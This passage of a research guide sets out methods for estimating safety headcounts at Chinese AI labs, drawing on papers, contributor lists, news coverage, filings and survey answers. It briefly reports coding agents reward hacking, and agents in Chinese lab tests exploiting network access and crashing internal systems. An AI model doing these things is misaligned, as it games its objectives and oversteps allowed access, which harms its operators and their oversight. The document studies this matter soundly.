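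The rule requires two safety papers because one can be a side project. Requiring three would exclude more people who don't mainly work on safety, but also more of the real safety staff. With any threshold, the final total should count each person once for the whole year, no matter how many papers they worked on.

### People with the same name

Papers usually print Chinese names in the Latin alphabet without tone marks, so 王伟, 王薇 and 王维 all become Wei Wang. This matters most at the step that requires an author to have two papers, because a namesake's paper can be counted toward the two.

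A study of DeepSeek probably contains errors of this kind. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025), from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to look up where the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers had studied and worked. They found profiles for 211 people, and past or present affiliations for 201 of them.

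Some of those affiliations are odd for staff at an AI company. The current ones include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, and the past ones include Pfizer, Amgen and a cancer centre in Houston. The catalogue probably mixed up DeepSeek's staff with doctors and chemists who share their names, although a few AI researchers do come from medicine. One of the nine people with five or more years at American institutions appears in the study only as "B. Zhang".

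An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In 2025, 31 people were on all five papers. Of the 28 with known affiliations, half had never studied or worked outside China. By June 2026 DeepSeek had published two more papers, and 31 people were on all seven, but only ten of them had never studied or worked outside China. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people unless the update's stricter inclusion rule changed the group. It seems unlikely that at least four of them took posts abroad while working on DeepSeek's models. New or wrongly merged records in the catalogue are a simpler explanation.

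In a safety count, the same mistake could credit a DeepSeek engineer with a stranger's alignment papers. The catalogue can also split one person into two profiles, for example under a full name and an initial, and each profile may then fail the two-paper test. Email addresses, regular co-authors, research subjects and names in Chinese characters on personal pages help to tell people apart. If a match is still doubtful, the estimate needs a low figure without it and a high figure with it.

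### Safety staff who don't publish

Even perfect matching finds only people who publish often enough. Suppose a safety researcher signs an average of m qualifying papers a year, and that the papers appear at random. The chance of signing at least two in a year is:

p = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

The subtracted part is the chance of signing none or exactly one. With invented publication rates, the two-paper rule would find these shares of a company's real safety researchers:

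| Average papers a year (m) | Found with a one-paper rule | Found with a two-paper rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 2 | 86% | 59% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% |

This gives a way to correct the count. Let A be the number of authors who pass every step, and f the fraction of them whose main job turns out not to be safety. The estimated number of safety researchers is then:

H = A × (1 − f) ÷ p

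If 12 authors pass but a quarter of them do other work, nine are left. At three papers a year the estimate is 11 researchers, at two it is 15, and at one it is 34. The publication rate therefore matters more than misclassifying a few authors. Measuring it requires checking how many members of a team sign papers, which is possible only if the members are known from another source, such as a staff page.

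Collecting two years of papers instead of one would raise the share found from 26 to 59 per cent for people who average one paper a year, but it would also include more people who have since left. Colleagues often write papers together, so members of a team tend to be counted or missed together. This makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

The formula leaves out people who never publish, and they may make up much of the middle count. ByteDance's red-teaming analysts, for example, were supposed to get their findings into training data and model releases, which doesn't require a paper. Employees of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, were the main writers of an international standard for testing the security of language models, which *The State of AI Safety in China* dates to April 2024. A search limited to papers would miss that work, and it can also miss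 research presented in talks. In July 2026 Labenz heard a talk in Shanghai on isolating the parts of a model that hold hazardous abilities, but he could find no paper on it online.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6 per cent) and no safety disclosure for 813, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately, and Chinese regulators review services before the public can use them. Some testing therefore almost certainly goes unpublished, and it could involve few people or many.

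### Authors who aren't safety staff

Counting papers can also overstate how many people work on safety, because people write about safety problems in the course of other work. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, quotes its conclusion that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Reward hacking means finding an unintended way to score well without doing the task properly. It is a central problem in alignment, but it also makes a coding agent less useful, so engineers have to deal with it even if they have no interest in safety. The paper could therefore count as safety research even if most of the people who wrote it belong in none of the counts of safety staff.

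Technical reports on new models raise the same difficulty. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Chinese labs had described agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashing internal systems. Whoever investigated could have been a safety specialist or the engineer whose system went down. An author's other publications from the same year can help distinguish the two. If someone has two such papers but most of their other work is about making models faster or better at coding, their main job probably isn't safety.

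Senior managers cause a similar overcount. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is among the 31 people listed on all five papers that Zegart and Johnston studied. An executive who is listed on every paper will pass a two-paper test as soon as the company publishes two safety papers. Authors may also be listed because they supplied data or computing power, and a few papers include contribution statements that can help identify these authors.

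Some authors no longer work at the company. If a fifth of a team leaves every year and the authors' latest papers describe work that is nine months old on average, about one in seven will have left. These rates are invented, but papers do come out some time after the work they describe. Departures are easiest to spot when a later paper lists a new affiliation for the author.

Students are especially likely to move on. ChinaTalk says AI safety in China has few full-time jobs outside poorly funded PhD programmes, and even committed graduates are expected to find other work eventually. A student who wrote two safety papers during a long internship may now be training a recommendation system, possibly at the same company.

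### DeepSeek's contributor lists

Contributor lists can include people who never write papers, whom a count based on safety papers would miss. Zegart and Johnston recorded how DeepSeek grouped the names in each of its first five reports. The totals below count each person once.

| Report | Date | People | How DeepSeek grouped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 authors, plus 53 other contributors | The 53 others: data annotation 36, business 8, compliance 7, design 2 |
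| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 | Research and engineering 105, data annotation 31, business and compliance 18, two groups at once 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 | Core contributors 4, contributors 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | Research and engineering 148, data annotation 30, business and compliance 17, two groups at once 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 194 | Core contributors 18, contributors 176 |

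None of the five DeepSeek contributor lists has a group for safety. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek lacked a safety team, because the groups are so broad. An alignment researcher would be listed under research and engineering, along with about 150 other people in the V3 report. Someone who wrote examples of refusals might be listed there or under data annotation. The Coder-V2 and R1 reports use labels such as "core contributor", which describe how much someone contributed, not what they worked on.

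The seven people in the compliance team are the closest thing to a published safety figure in these lists. They could belong in DeepSeek's broad count for January 2024 if they worked on rules for its AI products, although some may have handled contracts or company law. From May 2024 DeepSeek combined compliance with business, so the later lists don't give a separate number for compliance. The V3 report lists 18 people in the combined group, including one who is also listed under research and engineering.

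The lists are much more useful for estimating total staff than for counting safety staff. V3's list has 197 names, close to the total staff of fewer than 200 that The Strategist reported for February 2025. It puts 150 people under research and engineering, including two who were also in other groups, which matches the core team of about 150 that Global Times gave for early 2025. As a hypothetical example, if five of those 150 worked mainly on safety, they would make up 3.3 per cent of technical staff, or 2.5 per cent of everyone listed.

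Comparing one list with the next is riskier, because the people credited as authors can change even when the staff does not. DeepSeek's authors rose from 86 in January 2024 to 156 in May, mostly because of a change in who received credit. The January report also named 53 people in business, compliance, annotation and design without counting them as authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. If those 53 are included, the January total is 139 and the growth falls from 81 per cent to 12 per cent.

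Even one paper's contributors can be hard to count. The R1 report named 194 different people, while its online listing had 197 entries. Zegart and Johnston give the combined total as 200 in one place and 201 in another. Their breakdown gives 199, because two of the online entries are repeats, which leaves 195 people, and four others appear only in the report. An error of one or two is trivial in a total of about 200, but it would matter in a safety group of five.

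Adding up names from several years of papers creates a bigger error. The Hoover Institution found 356 people across DeepSeek's seven papers up to V4 in April 2026, while a Chinese report put the company's staff at just over 300 around that time. Anyone who left after 2024 is still among the 356. The latest list alone is a better guide to current staff, although it may also include people who worked on the model and then left.

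Tracing these people to their other work is also getting harder. The share of names with no known affiliation rose from about a tenth in 2025 to nearly a quarter in 2026 (85 of 356). In the earlier study, the people who had a profile but no affiliation had published very little, which suggests they were junior. A catalogue therefore works worst for new recruits, and for annotators and compliance staff who have no research record.

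### Using the lists of the other companies

The same approach can work for the latest reports on Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, MiniMax's models and ByteDance's Seed. Useful details to record from each report are the date, the number of different names, the group headings in their original language, and any marks for interns or people who have left. DeepSeek changed its headings from one report to the next, so an older report on a similar model may give roles that the latest one omits.

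A safety heading in a contributor list would be useful, but it would show only who helped with the safety of one model, perhaps for a few weeks, so counting the names wouldn't give a safety headcount. 安全 is as ambiguous in a heading as in a job title, and 对齐 could cover everyone who trained the model to follow instructions, including those who worked only on making it more helpful. The names need checking against other papers and job descriptions before they go into the narrow or middle count.

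For Qwen and Seed, the list may also leave out safety staff elsewhere in the parent company, such as Alibaba's AAIG. Comparing the contributor list with the bylines on the company's safety papers can reveal such omissions. Suppose 12 authors pass the steps for safety papers, and five are also on the model's contributor list. Those five probably work with the model team. The other seven may belong to a compliance or research unit elsewhere in the company, or may have joined or left between the two publications. The overlap can also help estimate how many safety staff appear on neither list.

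## Reading company announcements and Chinese-language news

Company announcements and news articles can reveal reorganisations that don't appear in job postings or papers. But they rarely include headcounts, and details often change as one outlet rewrites another's story. Both problems appeared when many outlets covered ByteDance's October 2026 reorganisation of its safety work. The only staffing number they gave was for people ByteDance hadn't hired yet.

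### Seed's alignment and preparedness department

On 13 October 2026, The Paper, a Shanghai news site, reported that an internal email at ByteDance Seed had announced a new department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Preparedness means work to assess and guard against severe risks from capable models. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), Yan Lin would lead the department and report to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. People from the Responsible AI team and some from the Chat team would transfer to it.

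The department's planned work included writing rules for how models should behave, evaluating their safety, doing alignment training, building safeguards and monitoring risks. It would deal with agents that exceed their authority and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its staff could therefore belong in either the narrow or the middle count, depending on their jobs.

Seed followed up the next day with a recruitment post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed was looking for ten researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. A Spanish translation of Seed's announcement in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* says it planned to hire ten people "initially" (*inicialmente*), so the team could grow by more than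 that.

Grading a report like this requires finding where it first appeared, separating the company's own words from other claims, checking the Chinese names of the teams, and working out whether each number is a count of staff, a count of vacancies or a target.

### Finding the first publication

The number of outlets carrying a story is a poor measure of how well supported it is. The Hong Kong financial news service etnet published *【ＡＩ】字節跳動Seed成立安全與對齊部門，加強智能體風險防範* (2026) at 13:53 on 13 October and credited The Paper. TechNode's article, which appeared at 15:32 Beijing time, also credited The Paper, as did Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

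Other outlets credited different sources. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) credited Sina Tech in *国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门*, and Lianhe Zaobao credited Science and Technology Daily and Huanqiu. A reader who followed only these credits might think four newsrooms had confirmed the story independently.

The articles by etnet, IT之家 and UDN share whole sentences, including one about cyberattacks by escaped agents, which suggests that they aren't independent reports. They count as one source whether the outlets copied each other or ByteDance gave several of them the same information.

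Chinese articles usually name their source in a phrase such as 据澎湃新闻报道 ("according to The Paper"), so readers can follow these credits from one article to the next, back towards the original. If the credits lead to two possible originals, such as articles from The Paper and Sina Tech, the publication times on the outlets' own sites can show which came first. Searching for an unusual sentence in quotation marks can also turn up earlier copies that nobody credited.

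Seed's WeChat post helps confirm The Paper's report. AsiaOne's account of the post describes safety and alignment as core capabilities that will determine whether models can be deployed at scale. The Chinese articles had attributed almost the same sentence to the Seed team a day earlier, so The Paper was probably working from genuine company material. This also means that the post and the article are not independent, and both may give ByteDance's preferred account.

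### Separating company text from other claims

One article can mix a company's own statements with background from a reporter or an unnamed source, so each claim needs its own grade. A simple scale has three grades:

- **Confirmed:** the company published the claim itself.
- **Reported:** a named outlet attributes the claim to a company document or a named person.
- **Unsourced:** the article gives no source, or only a vague phrase such as 据了解 ("it is understood").

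| Claim about Seed | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| It has an Alignment & Preparedness team | Seed's careers page and WeChat post | Confirmed |
| It is seeking ten researchers | Seed's careers page and WeChat post | Confirmed |
| Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui | Internal email, through The Paper | Reported |
| The Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team will move | Internal email, through The Paper | Reported |
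| It is the first Chinese frontier lab with such a department | 据了解 | Unsourced |

"Confirmed" means only that the company made the claim. A company can exaggerate its plans, and a hiring target may never be met.

Outlets can easily lose these grades when they rewrite a story. Lianhe Zaobao writes in its opening sentence that Seed announced (宣布) the department, and explains only later that the announcement was an internal email. UDN and etnet put 據了解, the traditional form of 据了解, before the claim that Seed was first. Yicai Global and AsiaOne attribute that claim to The Paper without the hedge. IT之家 states it as fact and puts "first in the country" (国内首家) in the headline.

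Reports can also differ in tense. UDN's opening sentence describes the department as already set up, while etnet writes that Seed will set it up (將成立) and that staff will transfer (將轉入). If the transfers hadn't happened by 13 October, a headcount for that date should include those people in their old teams.

### How large the department is

Yan Lin is the only person the coverage identifies as part of the department. The number of other staff depends on how many people transferred and how many new recruits have started, and the articles give neither figure.

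In the Chinese text, 部分 ("some") comes before the Chat team but not before the Responsible AI team, so it most naturally means that all of Responsible AI would move, along with part of Chat. TechNode's phrase "members of the existing Responsible AI team" could mean all of them or only a few.

It is hard to find out how large either team was. ByteDance Seed named eight teams on its website before the reorganisation. Chat wasn't one of them, but it may have been part of the language-model team. Responsible AI did have a page, ByteDance Seed's *Responsible AI*, which lists two selected papers from 2025 but no staff. One paper is about an agent with long-term memory and the other is about an agent that searches for academic papers. The two papers have 12 different authors in total, three of whom worked on both.

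The team may have been larger or smaller than those 12 names, because a paper can include outsiders and leave out colleagues. The papers' subjects suggest that some of the team's work had little to do with safety, so counting the whole Responsible AI team as safety staff before October may have produced too high a number.

The invented example below shows how the new department could change ByteDance's safety headcount.

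| Invented group | People in the new department | Already working mainly on safety at ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| From Responsible AI | 20 | 12 |
| From Chat | 10 | 4 |
| New recruits | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 16 |

If everyone in the department now works mainly on safety, the safety headcount has risen by 17, from 16 to 33. Fourteen of the 17 changed duties within ByteDance, and three joined the company. Counting all 33 as new safety staff would count the original 16 twice and give a total of 49.

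ByteDance could also have moved people without changing what they do. If the Responsible AI staff who built agents kept working on the same projects, the department would have more people than the number working on safety. New papers and job descriptions are the best public evidence of whether their work changed.

In mid-November 2026, about a month after the first post, ByteDance Seed was still inviting "10 top researchers worldwide" to apply on its careers page. This also leaves the number of recruits unclear, because nobody may have started by then, or several people may have started without the company updating the page. An estimate for that date should list the number of new recruits from this campaign as unknown, with zero as the low figure. Ten would be a reasonable high figure if the company had kept to its first target.

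### Checking the names of teams and people

In August 2026, ByteDance also formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, according to a TechNode report citing IT之家. This department is easy to confuse with Seed's new one. It is at the same level as Seed, Flow and Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese short-video business), so a list of Seed's staff might leave it out. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

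The department reportedly grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, which had supported TikTok, Seed and Dola, the overseas version of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot. TechNode lists the work as finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning data, setting standards and evaluating quality. Despite the department's name, none of these tasks is mainly about safety.

But some of its staff may well be safety staff. ByteDance advertised for safety and red-teaming analysts in Seed's Global Data team, which Outscal's copy of one advertisement also calls the "LLM Global Data Team". This team probably became the August department, or part of it, although the similar names don't prove it. If so, those analysts belong in the middle count, even though most of their colleagues don't belong in any of the counts.

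As an invented example, suppose the August department has 400 people, 20 of whom mainly test models for harmful output, and Seed's department has 33 people who all work on safety. The correct middle count for the two departments is then 53. Counting everyone in departments with "safety" in their names gives 433, while counting only Seed's department gives 33. Searching by name can therefore make the estimate too high or too low.

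Readers can also misread a department's Chinese name. 数据与安全 means "data and safety" or "data and security", while 数据安全 means "data security", which usually refers to protecting information. The only difference is 与 ("and"), which a headline writer might drop to save space. The original article or a company page is a safer source for the name than an English translation.

Counting TikTok's trust and safety department (信任与安全) would cause a much larger error. 陳 (2025) reported in *重新在美上架後不久 傳TikTok大砍全球四大區信任與安全部門員工*, based on a Reuters story about job cuts, that the department had 40,000 specialists worldwide. ByteDance said at the time that it had more than 150,000 employees. The article says the department was responsible for content review, so most of its staff probably handled TikTok videos and belong in none of the three counts. But if even one in a hundred worked on AI products, that would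 add 400 people to the broad count.

"Alignment" in a team's name can be just as misleading. In 2024, ByteDance had an Alignment team whose work included instruction tuning (training a model on examples of instructions and good answers), building reward models (which score a model's answers based on feedback from people or other AI models), and using those scores for further training. These methods can serve safety or helpfulness, so the team might have included many safety staff or very few.

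Seed's new department also has several English names. It is "Model-Alignment & Preparedness" in the email and "Alignment & Preparedness" on the careers page. IT之家 leaves out the "&", so the department appears to handle "alignment preparedness". These names almost certainly refer to one unit, so a list of ByteDance's safety teams should include it only once.

People's names cause similar trouble. Yan Lin is 严林 in Chinese, with the surname Yan first, so an English-language paper would probably give the name as Lin Yan. Both Responsible AI papers list a Yuan Lin, whose surname is presumably Lin. A careless reader could mistake the two for the same person and credit Yan Lin, the head of the new department, with two papers about agents.

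### Whether Seed was first

The claim that Seed was the first Chinese frontier lab with a separate safety and alignment department could be true even if other companies had already had safety teams for years, as long as those teams belonged to a company-wide compliance department. The term "frontier AI lab" (前沿AI实验室) is also loose enough that someone could exclude a company whose models they consider less advanced.

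Seed wasn't the first Chinese developer to have a named group working on alignment. The best counterexample in the evidence so far is Alibaba, whose AAIG group published *Oyster-I* on 3 September 2025, 13 months before the Seed email. The group also had its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AI Safety in China noted a 2025 Alibaba report on the company's alignment measures, red teaming and content screening.

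But neither publication shows that AAIG was a department inside Qwen. If AAIG served all of Alibaba, The Paper's claim could still be true. The title page of *Oyster-I* names the group but no individuals, so it doesn't give even a minimum number of staff.

Other companies are harder to judge. The Tencent paper and the Ant Group testing standard described earlier show that people at both companies worked on safety, but not how the companies organised them. A proper test of the claim would also cover Baidu, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Until someone does that, anyone making an estimate should attribute the claim to The Paper and shouldn't assume the other companies have no safety staff.

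A researcher can look for earlier units by searching for each company's Chinese name together with terms such as 大模型安全 (large-model safety), 安全与对齐 (safety and alignment), AI治理 (AI governance) and 负责任AI (responsible AI). Adding 成立 (set up) or 负责人 (person in charge) helps find reorganisations. The Chinese word for the unit gives some idea of whether it has its own staff.

| Chinese term | English | What it may mean for a headcount |
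|---|---|---|
| 部门 (*bumen*) | Department | Usually has its own head and staff |
| 团队 (*tuandui*) | Team | Can mean a few people or a large department |
| 实验室 (*shiyanshi*) | Laboratory | May have its own staff, or be a name that several teams publish under |
| 委员会 (*weiyuanhui*) | Committee | Members often have other main jobs |
| 专项 (*zhuanxiang*) | Special project | May borrow people from other teams for a limited time |

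A counterexample to The Paper's claim would have to be a separate department within a company's model organisation, predate Seed's department, and work on the safety and alignment of the company's own models. A committee of executives wouldn't qualify, nor would a laboratory that mostly looked for flaws in other companies' software. A department that another company set up after October 2026 wouldn't affect the claim, but later estimates should still include its staff.

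### Staff, vacancies and targets

Numbers in the news can refer to current staff, open vacancies or future plans. Chinese often distinguishes these with a word or two that a translation can easily omit. The examples below use an invented figure of 50.

| Chinese wording | Meaning | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| 现有50人 | Currently has 50 people | Staff |
| 在招50人 | Is hiring 50 people | Vacancies |
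| 计划扩招50人 | Plans to recruit 50 more people | Target for new hires |
| 计划扩至50人 | Plans to expand to 50 people | Target for total staff |
| 或超过50人 | Perhaps more than 50 people | Unconfirmed minimum |

Confusing 扩招50人 ("expand by 50") with 扩至50人 ("expand to 50") can cause a large error. If a team has 30 people and nobody leaves, the first would bring it to 80 and the second to only 50. The English phrases are just as easy to mix up.

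Seed's figure of ten researchers is a hiring target, while the nearly 100 American jobs in Bloomberg's report were vacancies, in work ranging from video generation to drug discovery. ByteDance didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions about the vacancies.

A headcount may be unusable if it is unclear which staff it includes. In a June 2025 article on ByteDance's robotics hiring, UDN cited IT之家 for the statement that the Seed team in mainland China had more than 200 people in 2024. It added that the number of regular employees (正式員工) in 2025 was "perhaps" (或) above 300. The article first calls Seed a robotics team but later describes its work on language, speech and vision, so the 300 could be the robotics group or all of Seed in mainland China. "Regular employees" probably excludes interns, and the figure may also exclude staff in Singapore and the United States.

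Using that 300 as a denominator could badly distort the safety share. A hypothetical safety headcount of 30 would be 10 per cent of 300 people, but only 2 per cent of Seed if the 300 were just the robotics group and Seed had a hypothetical 1,500 people in total. Until another source shows which group IT之家 meant, it is better to report the safety headcount without a share.

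## Using filings, voluntary commitments and survey answers

Formal documents answer some questions that news reports leave open. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose how many people they employ, which gives a better denominator than a newspaper's estimate. Several Chinese developers have also promised to fund safety teams. The Future of Life Institute has asked three of them how many people are on those teams, and only Z.ai has replied with a number.

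### Staff totals in company filings

Z.ai and MiniMax are both listed in Hong Kong. A company listing there publishes a prospectus describing the business to investors, then an annual report and a sustainability report each year. Z.ai listed in January 2026 and raised HK$4.35 billion (about $555 million), according to Mo and Chen's *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. It files under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, so a search for "Z.ai" or "Zhipu" may miss filings such as its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Searching for its stock code, 2513, is safer.

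A prospectus usually divides employees by function, such as research and development, sales, and administration. The total and the research figure can both serve as denominators. Safety staff are unlikely to have their own row, because a company can put alignment researchers under research and compliance officers under administration.

Hong Kong's reporting rules call for companies' sustainability reports to include staff turnover and a breakdown of the workforce by gender, age group, region and type of employment. Turnover gives a company-wide value for the departure rate, a, in the formula for estimating staff from vacancies, and two years of workforce totals give the growth rate, g. At an invented company where a is 0.2 and g is 0.3, four safety vacancies that each stay open for three months would imply a team of 32. The safety team may grow faster than the rest of the company, but using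 company-wide rates is still better than guessing both.

The Chinese versions of these reports use traditional characters, so the search term for alignment is 對齊, not 对齐. The word for safety, *anquan* (安全), is written the same way in both scripts, but in a sustainability report it often refers to safety at work, so a "safety officer" may be someone who handles fire safety.

Filings are more reliable than press reports because a company's directors are legally responsible for them. But the stock exchange doesn't vouch for their contents, as a standard notice at the start of Z.ai's results announcement states. Auditors check the accounts, but they don't normally check how a company classifies its staff by function.

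The financial data site Stock Analysis listed 883 employees on its page for Z.ai in January 2026 (*Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, 2026). The latest revenue figure there was for the half-year to June 2025, so the headcount may be just as old. Z.ai's revenue rose by 132 per cent in 2025, and its staff may have grown quickly too. The headcount is a reasonable denominator for 2025, but an estimate for late 2026 should use a newer figure from the company's own reports.

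Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also publish annual reports, but their group-wide staff totals include people who sell advertising or run online shops. Alibaba and Baidu are also listed in the United States, where foreign companies are expected to break down their staff by main activity if possible. Even a figure for technology staff would cover far more than AI.

A published number of security staff would have the same problem. Unless the company says these staff work on AI, it is safer to assume the number covers the whole group. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba Cloud with a two-layered approach to safety, in which the Qwen team works on the model and Alibaba has a separate security team. A headcount for that security team would leave out Qwen's safety staff and probably include many people who don't work on AI.

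### DeepSeek's total

DeepSeek isn't publicly listed, so its total headcount has to come from press reports. People's Daily Online's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek offers competitive salaries to attract top-tier talent* cited a China Fund News report that DeepSeek had around 150 staff in early 2025. Global Times later gave the same number for the same period, but as the size of the core team behind the R1 model.

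The two counts are probably not independent. The People's Daily Online article quotes an analyst's comments to Global Times, a newspaper in the same group, so both figures may come from China Fund News. The core-team reading fits better with the V3 contributor list, which suggests a total of just under 200 people, about 150 of them technical.

The later figure of more than 300, for the release of V4 in April 2026, comes from the Chinese outlet Jiemian. AsiaOne reported, from DeepSeek's recruitment notice, a June plan to at least double every department. That would bring the total to more than 600, but it is a target. The engineering posts that DeepSeek advertised in September don't show how many people had started since June.

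The plan to double every department also reveals little about how many people DeepSeek devotes to safety. It won't create a safety department if DeepSeek doesn't already have one. If the research department includes safety staff, doubling it could add more of them, but the recruits might all do other work.

Choosing the wrong total can change the estimated share of people working on safety by a factor of four. If DeepSeek had six safety staff, a hypothetical number, they would make up 4 per cent of 150 people, 2 per cent of 300 and 1 per cent of 600.

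| Company or unit | Staff | Date | Who is included | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 883 | Shown in January 2026, possibly counted in mid-2025 | Whole company | Fair, from a data site; check against the filings |
| DeepSeek | About 150 | Early 2025 | Probably the core technical team | Fair, but reports disagree on who is included |
| DeepSeek | Fewer than 200 | February 2025 | Whole company | Fair, and close to the 197 names in the V3 report |
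| DeepSeek | More than 300 | By April 2026 | Whole company | Fair, from one Chinese outlet |
| DeepSeek | More than 600 | No date set | Whole company, if it doubles | A target, unsuitable as a denominator |
| ByteDance | More than 150,000 | Early 2025 | Whole group | Good for the group, but far too broad for AI |
| ByteDance Seed | Perhaps more than 300 | 2025 | Regular employees in mainland China, possibly only in robotics | Poor |

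A company's total headcount should date from as close as possible to the same time as its safety headcount. This matters most for DeepSeek, where a year-old total could be half the current one.

### The safety commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance has close ties to a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) names eight of the companies: DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot aren't among them, so the full list is needed to tell whether any of those three signed.

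The companies agreed to "allocate resources to dedicated safety teams", in Concordia's translation. This is the closest thing to a staffing promise that Chinese developers have made together. Concordia's summary gives no minimum team size, so a company could keep the promise with two people or two hundred. The commitments are voluntary and have no binding enforcement.

The Chinese word behind "safety" is presumably *anquan*, which also means "security". The other commitments include testing models by attacking them, research on the safety of advanced AI, and stronger protection for data, software and hardware. A company could reasonably claim that its cybersecurity department was the dedicated team. An endorsement is therefore weak evidence that a company has anyone who belongs in the broad count, and even weaker evidence that it has anyone who belongs in the narrow count.

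CAICT followed up by asking the companies to send details, by 15 March 2025, of how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It wanted to compile examples of good practice for the industry. Team structures would help anyone estimating headcounts, because they could show whether the safety staff worked with the model team or in a compliance department. But companies could give these details to CAICT, a government institute, without making them public.

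In July 2025, four months after CAICT's deadline, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published Zhipu's survey answers, in which the company declined to describe its safety teams, calling the matter "company confidential". DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had also endorsed the commitments, have never completed the survey.

According to AI Safety in China, thirteen Chinese companies signed another set of commitments in early February 2026, on the safety of AI agents. A company may have signed both sets, so an estimate that uses both should count its safety team only once.

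### Ethics committees

Counting ethics committees as a sign of safety work could also inflate a headcount. On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other Chinese institutions issued rules that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead. An earlier draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase, according to AI Safety in China.

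Committee members usually have other jobs. For example, a head of research, a lawyer and an engineer may meet every few weeks to review proposals. Under the rule that safety must be a person's main work, none of them adds to the headcount. A committee of nine people who each spend two hours of a 40-hour week on reviews would supply 0.45 full-time equivalents.

Some reviewers may not be employees. The rules allow companies to outsource reviews to service centres, and certain high-risk projects need a further round of review by experts. A service centre can carry out either round, but not both for the same project. CAICT has said it may set up such a centre, in which case the same people at CAICT could do some of the work for several companies.

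Ethics review also covers topics that the three counts leave out. A committee might spend most of its time on consent for medical data or discrimination in a hiring tool. Someone a company employs full-time to run the reviews of its AI products belongs in the broad count as compliance staff, but the other committee members don't.

Companies may announce new safety committees because these rules require them. Having one therefore doesn't show that a company takes safety more seriously than others, and many announcements after April 2026 wouldn't mean that safety staff had increased.

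### The AI Safety Index questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire is the most direct public attempt to find out how many people AI developers devote to safety. The Summer 2026 version has 34 questions, and companies may skip any of them. In one, the institute asks for the name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff of each team "focused primarily on technical AI safety research".

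The definition is fairly close to a safety headcount. The question asks for full-time equivalents, but companies are told to count each person once, under their primary team, so part-time safety work by people on other teams isn't counted. The question excludes lawyers and content reviewers, so the answers can't give a broad count. It also asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's refusals, from longer-term research. This split is similar to the one between the middle and narrow counts, except that tests for dangerous abilities belong in the narrow count even when they are for the next product.

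Five of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index completed the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The table shows how each company answered the question about safety teams in three editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
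|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Confidential | 20 to 30, in three teams | 10+, in one team |
| DeepSeek | No survey reply | No survey reply | No survey reply |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | No survey reply | No survey reply |
| OpenAI | Described its teams, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey reply | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
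| Google DeepMind | No survey reply | Left this question blank | Left this question blank |
| Meta | No survey reply | No survey reply | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | 4, in two teams | Left this question blank | No survey reply |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the index | No survey reply |

Only Z.ai and xAI have ever given a number for their safety staff. OpenAI's 2026 answer lists eight subteams and projects, including preparedness, interpretability and safety oversight. Anthropic names alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team and safeguards. Meta names one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. These answers help find people in papers and job advertisements, but they can't be used to compare Z.ai's staff numbers with those of the three largest American labs.

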